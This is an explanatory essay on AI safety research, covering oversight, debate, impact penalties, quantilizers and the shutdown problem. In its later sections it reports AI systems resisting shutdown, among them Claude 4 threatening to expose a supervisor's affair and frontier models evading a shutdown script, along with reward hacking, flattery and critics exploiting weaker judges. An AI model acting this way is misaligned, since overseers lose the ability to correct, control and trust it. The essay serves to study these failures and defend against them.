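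MIRI described two extremes of autonomy. At one extreme is a fully autonomous system with superhuman abilities, about which it is uniquely difficult to guarantee anything. At the other is a system that is no smarter than its users and does only what they would do or tell it to do. Such a system should fail in milder ways, but it gives up much of the benefit of advanced AI. MIRI thought that detecting ambiguity was probably too weak a restriction on its own, and that strict imitation was probably too inefficient to build. Its more moderate option was informed oversight.

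### Asking when the answer is unclear

Suppose a cooking robot finds the fridge nearly empty and notices the family's cat. Nothing in its training has settled whether cats are food. A robot that could detect ambiguity would recognise this as an open question and ask somebody. (A robot with conservative concepts, one of the autonomy-preserving methods, would assume that the cat is not food and carry on.)

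An active learner is a program that chooses which examples people should label. Much like "Knows What It Knows" learning, it looks for examples where the rules that fit its data give different answers. For the tank detector, one rule uses the type of tank and another uses the brightness of the photograph. The learner could choose a photograph of an American tank in sunshine, for which the two rules give different answers, and a single label from a person would then eliminate the brightness rule.

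Most such methods assume that new cases will resemble the training data. Taylor and colleagues pointed out that using the system can make this assumption false. The Soviets might start disguising their tanks once they learned about the detector, much as spammers change their messages to get past filters. Another method, conformal prediction, gives a set of answers that contains the right one about 95% of the time, and the set has several answers when the case is ambiguous. But it needs almost the same assumption about the data, and a 5% error rate is far too high where one mistake could be catastrophic.

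Taylor and colleagues considered the technical challenge the same as that of distributional shift in the concrete problems agenda. That agenda also covers what a system should do once it detects a situation it can't handle reliably. In a complicated task, it may be unclear what to ask, and in an emergency nobody may have time to answer. The main drawback of the method is that a robot that asks about every unfamiliar ingredient is of little use, but one that asks less often will sometimes guess wrong.

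### Imitating a trusted person

A designer could go further and give the system the sole objective of doing what a trusted person would have done if given time to think. Taylor and colleagues borrowed Christiano's argument that a system which optimised this objective correctly would do no worse than the person would have done with the system's abilities.

To make the problem precise, researchers imagined a system, A, that has to answer questions as one particular person would, after studying that person's earlier answers. One way to score A is to train a second system, B, to tell A's answers from the person's, and to reward A when B can't. A's training is only as good as B. If B understands grammar but not content, A will learn to write grammatical answers that may be wrong.

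Imitation limits the system to what the person would have thought of doing. It can also be harder than the task itself. To imitate an engineer designing a new type of jet engine, a system might need a detailed psychological model of that engineer. Taylor and colleagues thought training a system to do the engineering directly might be much easier, and they did not know whether imitation could extend to such complex work.

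Imitation has since proved effective in large language models, which developers first train to predict text that people wrote. But this falls short of the robust imitation of a trusted person that the 2016 agenda described. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) note in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* that these models learn from almost everyone who writes, including people who lie, and that the context determines which kind of person a model imitates. Imitation also doesn't keep a system at a human level, because a model can draw on more knowledge than any one person has, use software tools, and run as many copies that exchange information quickly.

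### Helping the overseer

Instead of training a system to copy a person, developers can let it propose its own actions and train it on a person's ratings of them. The rater must be able to judge the work, and being more intelligent than the system does not guarantee this. Taylor and colleagues gave the example of a system that writes novels. It might plagiarise a book without its human overseer noticing, even if it were much less intelligent than the overseer, because copying is easier than detecting a copy.

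Informed oversight is the problem of training a system to act in ways that its overseer can assess. Christiano suggested that the system produce a report with each action. A system that writes novels, for example, would list the works it had borrowed from, and its training would reward an informative list even when the list lowered the novel's score. Taylor and colleagues did not know what such reports should contain in general, since a list of sources reveals plagiarism but not unanticipated faults. The method takes up the overseer's time and discourages good actions that the system cannot explain.

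"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" proposed research on scalable oversight because the best measure of a system's work can take too long to apply after every training run. For a cleaning robot, that measure might be how satisfied its user would be after inspecting the office for several hours. The paper's main proposal was to show the robot its true reward in only a small fraction of runs while still judging it on all of them. The robot would have to learn which easily observed signals, such as the absence of visible dirt, predict the true reward and when they stop doing so. As a first experiment, the paper suggested teaching a program to balance a pole while showing it the reward on a random 10% of attempts.

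"Scalable oversight" originally referred to the problem of feedback being too expensive, while "informed oversight" referred to the problem that systems might be too complex or deceptive to judge even if feedback were cheap. Researchers now generally use "scalable oversight" for both, meaning the supervision of AI systems by less capable people or models.

### Training from human feedback

The most widely used method of this kind is reinforcement learning from human feedback. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) cites a 2017 paper led by Christiano for it. Developers train a second model to predict people's ratings of a system's outputs, then reward the system for outputs the second model scores highly. This lets a limited number of human judgements guide a lot of training, which is much what researchers had called for in the concrete problems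 agenda. From 2022 the method became a standard step in turning text predictors into assistants, and developers also began to replace some of the human raters with AI models.

Both human and AI raters have weaknesses. Elasky and colleagues note that human ratings are expensive and that developers usually collect them in advance, so they fit the system less well as it changes. AI ratings are cheaper but vary in quality, and a system can learn to exploit their errors. Human approval is also an imperfect measure of good work. In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (September 2026), Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, gives flattery as an example that most users have met, explaining that text that tells people what they want to hear often scores better than text that is true.

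This method grew out of work on deferring to people, but it does not make a finished system less autonomous. The raters judge samples during training, and nobody has to check what the system does afterwards. Developers now use human feedback in building agents that work for long periods without supervision. They have adopted the part of the 2016 programme that makes systems more useful, and have largely left product designers to decide how much to restrict those systems.

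### How well weaker judges supervise stronger systems

A serious objection to any human checking is that it fails when people cannot judge the work. The main reply is that other AI systems can help them judge it. In debate, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two equally capable systems argue for opposing answers, and a weaker judge decides between them. Its proponents hope that a false argument is easier to expose than to defend.

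Elasky and colleagues tested a version of debate in which one model proposes a solution and a critic may agree or disagree with it. They compared this with a format in which only the proposer speaks, using 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles, all with known answers. The critic raised the judge's score on a balanced measure of accuracy by 7 to 16 percentage points for three of the five pairs of models, and made no significant difference for the other two.

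The critic helped when it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and when the judge checked its claims instead of summarising them. Most of the benefit came from rejecting wrong solutions, and further rounds of argument added nothing measurable. Elasky and colleagues suggest testing for both conditions before relying on a critic, but acknowledge that five pairs cannot establish a general rule.

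A judge that works well in a test may still fail in training, when a system has thousands of chances to learn the judge's weaknesses. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a model on mathematics problems with a weaker model as judge. The trained model played both the solver and a critic who argued that the solution was wrong. The judge voted eight times on each solution, and if it accepted the solution six times, the solver received a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The researchers had the correct answers but used them only to measure the results.

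Without a critic, the solver's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell, which is reward hacking. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without one, and stayed near its peak for much longer. Training directly on the correct answers gave 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap. The stability probably matters more than the two extra points, because developers without an answer key cannot tell when accuracy has peaked and training should stop.

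This success depended on limiting the critic to 150 words. In early runs without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer comments and soon won almost every exchange, whether or not the solution was right. The limit fixed this but also kept the critic from fully explaining complicated errors. Kenton and colleagues think training with debate will probably produce a critic that exploits the judge unless designers add a restriction like this.

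People may benefit from debate more reliably than AI judges do. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, ran five experiments with 507 people on ten little-known scientific and technical developments. Each person chose between a true and a false statement, read an exchange between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. About half started with a mistaken general belief about the topic. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single AI adviser argued for one answer, which could be wrong, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that chance could easily explain.

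After a debate, people still chose wrongly more than 40% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Groups did better, reaching 65.3% accuracy when the researchers combined their members' answers by weighted voting. Among AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, although that fall was not statistically significant. Both models answered most questions correctly before the debate, so their accuracy had less room to improve than people's did.

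Help from AI can also make people less watchful. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on tasks relevant to safety. With AI assistance, people corrected the AI's errors less often, even when their overall accuracy rose. This is a problem for oversight, because a human overseer is there mainly to catch the AI's errors.

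The success of oversight also depends on how far ahead of its overseer a system is. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, studied chains of supervision, in which a trusted model checks a stronger one, which then checks a still stronger one. They measured the gap in general ability on the Elo scale used in chess, where a 400-point lead means the stronger player should score about ten times as much as the weaker. At a gap of 400, they estimated that oversight would succeed 51.7% of the time in debate and between 9.4% and 13.5% of the time in three other games, including one about finding deliberately sabotaged code. All four rates fall further as the supervised systems become stronger.

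The reply therefore only partly answers the objection. Critics can help a weaker judge assess a wider range of work, but none of these experiments shows that the judge could safely be the only protection against a much stronger system.

### A system that only predicts

Another objection is that training a system to imitate or please people may give it goals of its own. Bengio and colleagues argued in 2025 that people write to further goals such as staying alive and gaining influence, so a system that imitates their writing may reproduce those goals in situations its developers did not foresee. Training on approval adds the goal of pleasing the raters, which a system can also achieve by deceiving them. On this view, the methods that MIRI grouped under reduced autonomy could produce an agent that only appears to defer to people.

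They proposed a different kind of system, Scientist AI, that would explain the world without trying to change it. They argue that dangerous agency requires intelligence, a range of possible actions, and goals. Scientist AI would keep the intelligence, but its only action would be to state how probable an answer is, and its training would be designed to leave it without goals.

The system has two parts. A world model proposes theories to explain the data, and an inference machine combines the theories into a probability for each answer. The weight of each theory follows Bayes' rule, with a preference for simplicity:

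P(theory | data) ∝ P(data | theory) × 2^(−length of the theory in bits)

If two theories fit the data equally well and one is ten bits shorter, the shorter theory gets about 1,000 times the weight. When several theories remain plausible, the system's answers stay uncertain. Each question has only one correct probability given the data and starting assumptions, so a perfectly trained system could not choose an answer for its effect on people. Real training would only approximate this, but more computing power should bring it closer to the ideal.

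Such a system could help scientists and also act as a guardrail for an ordinary agent. It would estimate the probability that each action the agent proposes would cause harm, and other software would block the action if the estimate were too high. The agent would keep its abilities but lose some of its autonomy. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* (2026), Bengio launched the organisation LawZero in June 2025, with $40 million from philanthropists, to build an alternative to the leading companies' AI.

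A sequel, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), answers the objection about goals in more detail. Its main safeguard against imitation is to separate what people say from what is true. If the training data include the sentence "AI will never surpass humans", the system records that a certain author wrote it, and estimates separately whether it is true. The other safeguard is that training never rewards a prediction for what happens after someone uses it. Otherwise a system that forecasts elections could improve its score by influencing voters.

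Bengio and colleagues prove a limit on the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor:

P(dangerous) ≤ C × R

They define R by grouping randomly initialised predictors according to how well each meets the training objective. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If R were one in a million and C were 100, the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor would be at most one in 10,000. They expect R to be tiny because a serious catastrophe would require many false reassurances that fit together, which random errors would hardly ever produce. They expect C to be small because nothing in the training directly rewards such a pattern.

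Bengio and colleagues prove the inequality, but they argue only that it is plausible that both numbers are small. A hidden planner could still form inside the network, and they accept that they have only partly solved the problem of finding out what a system knows but does not express. They list requirements for the step that separates claims from facts but give no algorithm for it. The result does not cover misuse, honest mistakes or agents that people build around the predictor. The last gap matters because anyone can connect a predictor to software that acts on its answers.

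### Whether restricted systems can compete

*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025), by Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues at Hugging Face, proposes a limit on agents rather than a new design. It describes five levels of agent, based on how much of a program the model controls. At the fourth level, the model decides which steps to take and when to stop, but people decide which functions it can use. At the fifth, it writes and runs new code. Developers can block a dangerous function in advance at the first four levels, but an agent at the fifth can create one that nobody foresaw.

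Mitchell and colleagues prefer semi-autonomous systems, in which people keep some control. They recall that in 1980 computers wrongly reported more than 2,000 Soviet missiles heading for North America, and people discovered the mistake by comparing different warning systems. They found no clear benefit in full autonomy, but they based this on a review of research and marketing and did not measure harms at each level of autonomy. It is also hard to decide which systems count as fully autonomous. Many coding agents now write and run their own programs, which puts them at the fifth level, full autonomy. But Mitchell and colleagues also define a fully autonomous agent as one that does so "beyond predefined constraints", which would exclude an agent confined to a secure test environment.

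The usefulness of coding agents raises the objection that restricted systems may not be competitive. If restrictions make a system slower, more expensive or less able, developers who leave them out will win customers, and a safe method cannot protect people if nobody uses it. Taylor and colleagues warned in 2016 that methods which fail to scale with intelligence would open a large gap between what people could do safely and what they could do efficiently. Bengio and colleagues accept that companies and countries are under pressure to build more autonomous systems, and cite an estimate that human-level AI would be worth about 10 quadrillion dollars.

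One reply is that the best restricted systems may be more useful than they seem. Bengio and colleagues think a predictor could suggest hypotheses and help design experiments without being an agent. If people could get much of the benefit of agents that way, governments might find it easier to agree on rules against the riskier systems. Using a predictor instead of an agent is plausible for scientific advice but less so for work that consists of taking actions, such as running a company's computers. A guardrail would suit that work better, but Bengio and colleagues say it must be at least as capable as the agent it checks. It would therefore be expensive to build, and every check would add some delay.

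Another reply is that keeping people involved could improve performance, since a team could outperform either people or AI systems alone if the two make different mistakes. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) warns that if AI alone consistently outperforms such teams, there will be little reason to keep people in most decisions, and calls this the default trajectory. Shi and colleagues found considerable potential for such teamwork, but on average the methods they tried for combining human and AI judgements did little better than whichever of the two was more accurate.

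Laws could require human oversight even where it is unprofitable, as Article 14 of the EU's AI Act does for high-risk systems. This would reduce the disadvantage for careful developers, since their competitors in the same market would face the same cost. It would not ensure the oversight works, because a company can assign approvals to someone who rarely catches errors.

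## Making AI systems safer while leaving them autonomous

Human oversight takes time and knowledge that people sometimes lack. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face, for example, exchanged far more messages than anyone could have read in real time. MIRI meant its other five machine-learning problems for such cases, where safety has to come from the system's own goals and how it pursues them.

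In a 2016 talk that MIRI published, Taylor used a sandwich-making robot to explain most of these problems. The robot might take the button that controls its reward and press it instead of making lunch. It might make a toxic sandwich, or do some damage on the way to the kitchen. If it would succeed 99.9% of the time by simply making the sandwich, it might raise that to 99.9999% by preventing anyone from switching it off. MIRI hoped that a system combining several partial remedies would deserve much more confidence than one with a single remedy.

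### Goals about the world

Suppose the designers train the robot with a camera, a scale, and a person who presses a button when there is food in the room. The robot could fool all three by putting a printed picture in front of the camera, putting a rock of the right weight on the scale, and tricking the person. It would then get the same training signal as for a real sandwich. Better sensors would be harder to fool, but Taylor and colleagues did not expect them to keep up with highly capable systems. They wanted to give the robot a goal about the room itself, and thought the whole problem of reward hacking could be seen as a failure to specify such goals.

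They suggested using the robot's own model of the world. A person puts a real sandwich in the room while the robot watches, and the designers record the state *G* that the robot believes the world is in. A function φ reduces each state to a short list of features. The robot then scores any state *S* by how close its features are to those of *G*:

U(*S*) = −‖φ(*S*) − φ(*G*)‖²

The result depends on which features φ keeps. Taylor and colleagues proposed features that help predict what the robot would observe after any action it might take. A picture of a sandwich and a real sandwich look the same from the front, but moving the camera would reveal the paper. The two states therefore have different features, and the picture gets a low score.

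A cleverer robot could unplug its sensors and connect itself to a virtual world where the sandwich looks right from every angle. Taylor and colleagues thought it might help to require that the features change slowly. Just before the robot enters the virtual world, it can still turn back and see that there is no sandwich, so the features of that state are far from those of a real sandwich. If the features cannot jump, they must still be far away just after it enters. Taylor and colleagues had not formalised or tested this idea.

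A system can satisfy even a goal about real objects by making strange ones. Suppose designers show a system 10,000 screwdrivers and 10,000 other objects, then ask it to make more screwdrivers. If its concept of a screwdriver is too simple, it may make tiny ones because they are cheaper. If its concept covers only the exact screwdrivers it has seen, it cannot make any, since no copy is perfect. A conservative concept would lie between these two.

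The obvious method, training a classifier and building whatever it most confidently labels a screwdriver, tends to find the classifier's mistakes. In a real case from Taylor's talk, a tiny change to a picture of a panda made a classifier label it a gibbon with 99% confidence. Designers could instead train a second system to tell new screwdrivers from the original ones, and have the robot try to make screwdrivers that system can't distinguish. But a difference can be much easier to detect than to remove, and a robot without the exact shade of paint would fail every time. Taylor and colleagues were also unsure whether "conservative concepts" form a natural category.

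### Side effects and the vase

A robot can make a sandwich correctly and still break a vase on the way to the table. Amodei and colleagues considered penalizing change in general, to avoid having to list every breakable object. The simplest version of this penalty measures how much the world differs from how it was when the robot started.

In an otherwise empty room, this penalty makes the robot walk around the vase. But it also gives the robot a reason to prevent changes that it did not cause. If the owner comes to take the vase away, the robot can be expected to try to stop her. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) demonstrated this problem in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, using a simulated restaurant where a conveyor belt carries sushi to a hungry customer. They tried three ways of measuring change. With two of them, the agent took the sushi off the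 belt, although it could have reached its goal just as quickly without touching it. An agent with no penalty usually left the sushi alone.

The next version compares the world with how it would be if the robot had done nothing from the start. The owner would have taken her vase in either case, so the robot has no reason to interfere. This version fails when the robot's job is to rescue a vase about to fall off a conveyor belt. If the robot had done nothing, the vase would have broken, so an intact vase counts as a change, and the robot receives a penalty for it at every step. In Krakovna and colleagues' experiments, most variants of this penalty produced an agent that took the vase off the belt, collected its reward, and then put the vase back on the belt to break.

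*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) compares each action only with doing nothing at that moment. Once the vase is safe, doing nothing keeps it safe, so the robot has no further penalty to avoid. But this comparison misses delayed harm. If the robot puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still intact a moment later. By the time it breaks, doing nothing would no longer save it, so the robot is never penalized for the damage. To catch such harm, the robot has to predict what would happen over several further steps if it took the action and then did nothing, and compare that with doing nothing from the start.

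Designers also have to decide how to measure a difference between two states. One measure asks how hard it would be to get back to the comparison state. A broken vase makes that impossible, so the robot gets the maximum penalty whether it breaks one vase or a hundred. Turner and colleagues instead measured how much an action changes the agent's ability to achieve other goals. They called the method attainable utility preservation:

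penalty(*s*, *a*) = Σ*ᵢ* |Q*ᵢ*(*s*, *a*) − Q*ᵢ*(*s*, ∅)|

adjusted reward = R(*s*, *a*) − λ × penalty(*s*, *a*) / Σ*ᵢ* Q*ᵢ*(*s*, ∅)

Here R is the reward for the task, and Q*ᵢ*(*s*, *a*) is how well the agent could still do at some other goal *i* after taking action *a* in state *s*. ∅ means doing nothing, and λ sets how cautious the agent is. Suppose there are two other goals, each with a value of 10 if the agent does nothing, and one of them requires the vase. Breaking the vase reduces that goal's value to 0, so the penalty is 10, which is divided by the two goals' combined value of 20. With λ at 0.67, Turner and colleagues' default, breaking the vase reduces the agent's reward by about 0.34. If finishing the task gives a reward of 1 and a detour reduces it by only 0.1, the agent walks around the vase.

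The other goals don't have to involve vases, because breaking a vase prevents the agent from reaching any state where that vase is intact, which changes what it can achieve for almost any goal. Turner and colleagues generated the goals at random and found that as few as five were enough. They tested the method in five small simulated worlds, including one with a vase on a conveyor belt and one with an off-switch. An agent using the full method behaved well in all five, while an ordinary agent caused damage or disabled the switch in three.

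The formula penalises gains as well as losses to discourage the agent from disabling its off-switch. An agent that is about to be shut down can keep all its options by disabling the switch, and this would bring no penalty if only losses counted. Because the formula counts any difference from doing nothing, disabling the switch brings a large penalty, provided that the agent looks far enough ahead. A simpler version that looked only one step ahead did not prevent this. The agent could still have disabled the switch after one idle step, so disabling it immediately seemed to change very little. With the settings in the experiments and an auxiliary goal of simply staying on, the penalty for disabling the switch would have been 1 instead of 250.

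These results come from worlds with only a few squares, and the method has limits that a larger world would make worse. Doing nothing can itself cause harm. In an example from Krakovna and colleagues, an agent is driving on a winding road, where doing nothing means a crash. The agent would receive no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, because the crash would have spilled it anyway. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, add that the original method requires the agent to work out the best it could do at every auxiliary goal, offers no principled way to choose λ, and gives no guarantee about how often harm will occur.

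Better measurement might not remove another difficulty. Taylor and colleagues imagined asking a system to build a house for a homeless family. The house should change the world substantially by improving the family's life for years. A system penalized for changing the world, compared with having done nothing, could reduce its penalty by building the house and keeping the family out. Taylor and colleagues suggested treating whatever follows from achieving the goal as intended, and other changes as side effects. But if a badly built house later collapsed, that would also follow from achieving the goal, and so would count as intended.

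### Quantilizers

A penalty on side effects is part of the system's objective, and a capable system may pursue that part too hard as well, for example by working to stop bystanders from noticing it. Mild optimisation is meant to make the system stop once it has done well enough. Setting a threshold does not ensure this. Suppose a system has to make at least 1,234,567 paperclips with a 99.9% chance of success. The first plan it thinks of might be to make as many paperclips as physically possible, which would meet the threshold.

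Taylor proposed another approach, the *quantilizer*, in a paper that MIRI announced in 2015. A quantilizer starts with a probability distribution over actions that people trust, such as the probability that a person would take each action. It ranks the actions by expected score, keeps the top fraction *q* of the distribution, and picks an action from that fraction at random.

This gives a limit on the harm that a badly written score can cause. Let *p*(*a*) be the probability of action *a* under the trusted distribution, and let *c*(*a*) be a cost, never below zero, that the designers forgot to include in the score. Within the top fraction, the quantilizer takes each action with probability *p*(*a*)/*q*. It never takes any of the others. So:

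expected cost = Σ [*p*(*a*)/*q*] × *c*(*a*), over the top fraction

≤ (1/*q*) × Σ *p*(*a*) × *c*(*a*), over all actions

The second line adds back the actions that the quantilizer left out, which cannot lower the total because no cost is negative. The sum in that line is the expected cost of choosing an action directly from the trusted distribution. A quantilizer's expected cost is therefore at most 1/*q* times that amount, even if the designers failed to account for some costs.

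Suppose a trading program has 10,000 possible plans, all equally likely under the trusted distribution, and one of them would crash the market and cost other people $1 billion. Picking a plan at random has an expected cost of $100,000. With *q* at 1%, the quantilizer picks at random from the 100 most profitable plans. If the crash is one of them, the expected cost is $10 million, or 100 times as much. A program that always chose the most profitable plan would be certain to crash the market if that plan were the most profitable. According to MIRI, no other method that limits costs in this way has a higher expected score than quantilizing.

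*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares quantilizing to picking an apple at random from a large heap with one rotten apple in it. You can trust the choice without trusting every apple. The paper also asks how to estimate the expected harm and how much risk to accept, which quantilizing does not answer. If 1% of the trusted plans were disastrous, they could make up the entire top 1%.

Repeated choices weaken the guarantee. One choice from the top 1% makes any action at most 100 times as likely as before, but two separate choices can make a particular pair of actions 10,000 times as likely. This matters when the harm comes from a combination of actions. For example, a trading program might buy or sell one share every minute while another computer records the trades as ones and zeros and then runs the record as software. Each trade would be ordinary, but the sequence could produce almost any program.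 Choosing the whole sequence at once would restore the original limit, but people would then need a trusted distribution over very long plans.

*Quantilizers and Generative Models* suggests approximating a quantilizer by sampling several proposals from a language model that imitates capable people and keeping the best. With one sample, the system can do about as much as the person it imitates, so it is very unlikely to take over the world or to solve hard problems in quantum chemistry. More samples make it more capable and less safe. Picking the best of *n* samples makes no action more than *n* times as likely, so the expected harm is at most *n* times that of a single sample. This guarantee assumes that the model's usual behaviour is safe, which may not be true of a model trained on almost everyone's writing.

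Quantilizing may also help with the false sandwich. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) considers agents whose reward signal is wrong in some states. An agent that maximises the signal may seek out a state where a broken sensor reports a huge reward. A quantilizing agent chooses at random among the states with high reported reward, so it will usually end up in a good one as long as few of them are corrupt. It gives up some reported reward but often gets more of what its designers wanted. The guarantee is weaker where the agent has to keep moving and can spend little time in good states.

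### The shutdown problem

The last of the five problems concerns instrumental incentives, which are reasons to do something because it helps with almost any goal. Money, computing power and continued operation are useful whether a system makes sandwiches or writes stories. Most research has focused on continued operation. Thornley (2024), in *The Shutdown Problem*, asks for an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. A useless machine could meet the first two conditions, so the difficulty is meeting all three.

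Suppose an agent gets 10 points for finishing its task and 0 if someone shuts it down first, and there is a 50% chance that someone will. It expects 5 points if it leaves the shutdown button alone and 10 if it disables the button, so it would give up any amount below 5 points to disable it. If the agent instead got 20 points for shutting down, it would gain by getting people to press the button. *Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024) nevertheless proposes giving AI systems the goal of being shut down, arguing that the incentive to manipulate people is not so serious.

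In 2010, Stuart Armstrong proposed a compromise called utility indifference. If the agent is shut down, its designers give it as much utility as it would have expected from continuing. In the example, both amounts are 10, so the agent gains nothing by disabling the shutdown button or getting someone to press it.

The flaw is that an indifferent agent also has no reason to keep the shutdown button working. *Human Control* (2023) points out that such an agent does not prepare for the possibility of a shutdown instruction, and may build other agents that ignore one. The exact compensating reward also matters. Ryan Carey's *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) examines a simple version that gives the agent the reward it expects once it has reached the point where someone might press the button. The agent still has a reason to avoid reaching that point if it expects more reward on a route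 with no button.

A later result suggests that adjusting an agent's reward may never be enough to make it corrigible. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that no single reward function can make an agent meet all of the paper's five criteria for corrigibility in every environment that includes an off-switch and a way to tamper with the reward. The proof applies to agents that maximise the total of one reward over time, so it doesn't rule out other kinds of agent meeting the criteria.

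In 2026, Carissa Cullen and colleagues trained agents to have no preference between a longer and a shorter life, while doing as well as possible in whatever time they had. This worked almost perfectly in small grid worlds where agents collect coins. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) objects that such agents give up too much. In one example, a game with two coins lasts two moves, and pressing a button adds three more, which is enough time to collect both. An agent trained this way presses the button only half the time, and would still do so if the longer game offered a thousand coins. It gives up these coins because of the same lack of preference that keeps it from resisting shutdown, so designers cannot easily fix this problem without making the agent less safe.

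Thorstad also doubts that the problem is as hard as Thornley's theorems suggest. The theorems show that, under certain conditions, an agent that expects to do better by staying on will prevent shutdown. But a request to shut down gives the agent new information. A dog that wants to eat something it found on a walk may still drop it when told to. Similarly, if people urgently ask an agent to stop and it cares at all about what they want, it has reason to think that carrying on would be harmful.

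This reply depends on the agent having roughly the right goals. Taylor and colleagues had considered agents that defer to people because they are uncertain what people want, and warned that the usual incentives would return if such an agent became confident in a wrong view of what people want. An agent convinced that people value only pleasure might ignore their objections and give them opiates.

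### Whether language models resist shutdown

Since 2025, researchers have tested these ideas on language models. In one experiment, Anthropic gave Claude 4 a set of fictional emails implying that a supervisor was having an affair and planned to shut the model down. The model threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown.

Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research ran a larger and less dramatic test, which Thorstad describes in detail. They asked 13 models to solve maths problems and to run a command each time they wanted the next one. Partway through, a message warned that running the command again would start a script to shut the model down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted in 88% to 95% of runs.

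Thorstad does not find this surprising, since the models had a task to finish and no instruction to accept the shutdown. When the prompt told them to comply, the rate fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate was still 67% when the prompt explained that the shutdown should go ahead even if it interrupted the task, but fell to 2% when the prompt said that the instruction "should take priority over literally any other instruction". Results varied with the set-up, and *Existential Indifference* (2026) cites a peak of 97% in Palisade's work even when models were explicitly told not to interfere.

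In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, Rajamanoharan and Nanda of Google DeepMind disputed what the behaviour meant. They read Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning in Palisade's test and concluded that the model was misguidedly trying to complete what it saw as its main task. When they made it clear that accepting shutdown came first, it stopped resisting. According to Thorstad, three leading models also stopped resisting when they were told in the prompt how to shut down, and when they were told that they would be wiped and replaced by a more capable model. If the models had been trying to survive, being told they would be wiped should have made them resist more.

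In the discussion of *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, one reader thought ambiguity was the wrong explanation. In this reader's view, the model recognises that staying on would help with many goals but does not treat this as a strong enough reason to disobey a clear order. Another reader distinguished a narrow incentive to avoid shutdown, in which the model is trying to finish its current task, from a general one, in which training has made the model preserve itself whatever its task. The experiments show at most the narrow incentive.

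The narrow form is enough to create the shutdown problem, however. Taylor's robot has no wish to live and disables its switch only to make the sandwich more certain. Rajamanoharan and Nanda's finding is therefore good evidence against a general drive to survive, but it fits the original argument about incentives quite well. Instructions changed the behaviour easily, which fits that argument less well. An agent with a fixed goal would resist a clear order as firmly as a vague one, but most of the models resisted clear orders less firmly.

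Thorstad adds that nothing important was at stake in Palisade's test, that it used a single task, and that most of the lasting resistance came from one model. He concludes that the test is weak evidence about whether future systems would resist when people were trying to prevent a catastrophe. He seems right about forecasting, but the results are not reassuring about design, because people in an emergency cannot count on finding wording that makes a system comply.

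In *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), Migliarini and colleagues test for self-preservation without giving the model a shutdown script to avoid. They ask a model to decide whether new software should replace old software. In one version the model is the old software, and in the other it is the proposed replacement. A model shows bias if it invents costs of switching when it would be replaced, but dismisses the same costs when it would be the replacement. This design rules out the explanation that the model is only trying to finish a task, but it measures only what the model recommends.

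*Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) tests a small model by having it choose between "keep" and "stop", and notes that choosing "keep" does not prove that the model has a motive to survive. It also cites a 2023 study by Perez and colleagues, in which models with more training from human feedback expressed a stronger wish to avoid shutdown. If that holds generally, such training may have made models slightly less willing to let people switch them off. A newer method, *ShutdownMod* (2026), turns existing records of agents' work into shutdown tests, which could reduce the reliance on a few invented scenarios.

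### Where the division blurs

MIRI imagined two cooking robots. One asks whether the cat is food, which makes it somewhat less autonomous because it needs a person to answer. The other keeps its autonomy by assuming that cats are not food. MIRI thought it safer for a cooking robot to recognise too few foods than too many.

A robot that asks its owner whether to cook the cat and a robot that leaves the cat alone both first have to notice that the cat is a doubtful case. Taylor and colleagues suggested defining a conservative concept as the set of things that a system considers unambiguously positive, so one detector could serve both robots. They would then differ only in a setting for what to do when in doubt, which an owner could change from "ask" to "leave it alone" when going on holiday. The robot that leaves doubtful things alone may also end up depending on people, because if nothing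 in the fridge is clearly food, it can't cook until somebody goes shopping.

With quantilizers, the change from reducing autonomy to leaving it intact is more gradual, and no particular value of *q* separates the two. If the trusted distribution consists of what a person would do, setting *q* to 100% gives plain imitation, which MIRI placed among the methods that reduce autonomy. As *q* gets closer to zero, the system becomes more like an ordinary maximiser.

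Impact measures can become a form of oversight. Taylor and colleagues suggested asking the operator about possible side effects, since only the operator knows which ones are acceptable. Overman and Bayati kept the form of Turner and colleagues' penalty but replaced its random goals with scores from a group of overseers, such as smaller language models. The penalty grows as the overseers' scores for an action differ more from their scores for a cautious default, such as handing the decision to someone else. In Overman and Bayati's tests, weaker overseers restrained a stronger coding agent that was working against its users. No person has to approve each action, so the agent remains autonomous from its user, though not from the overseeing models.

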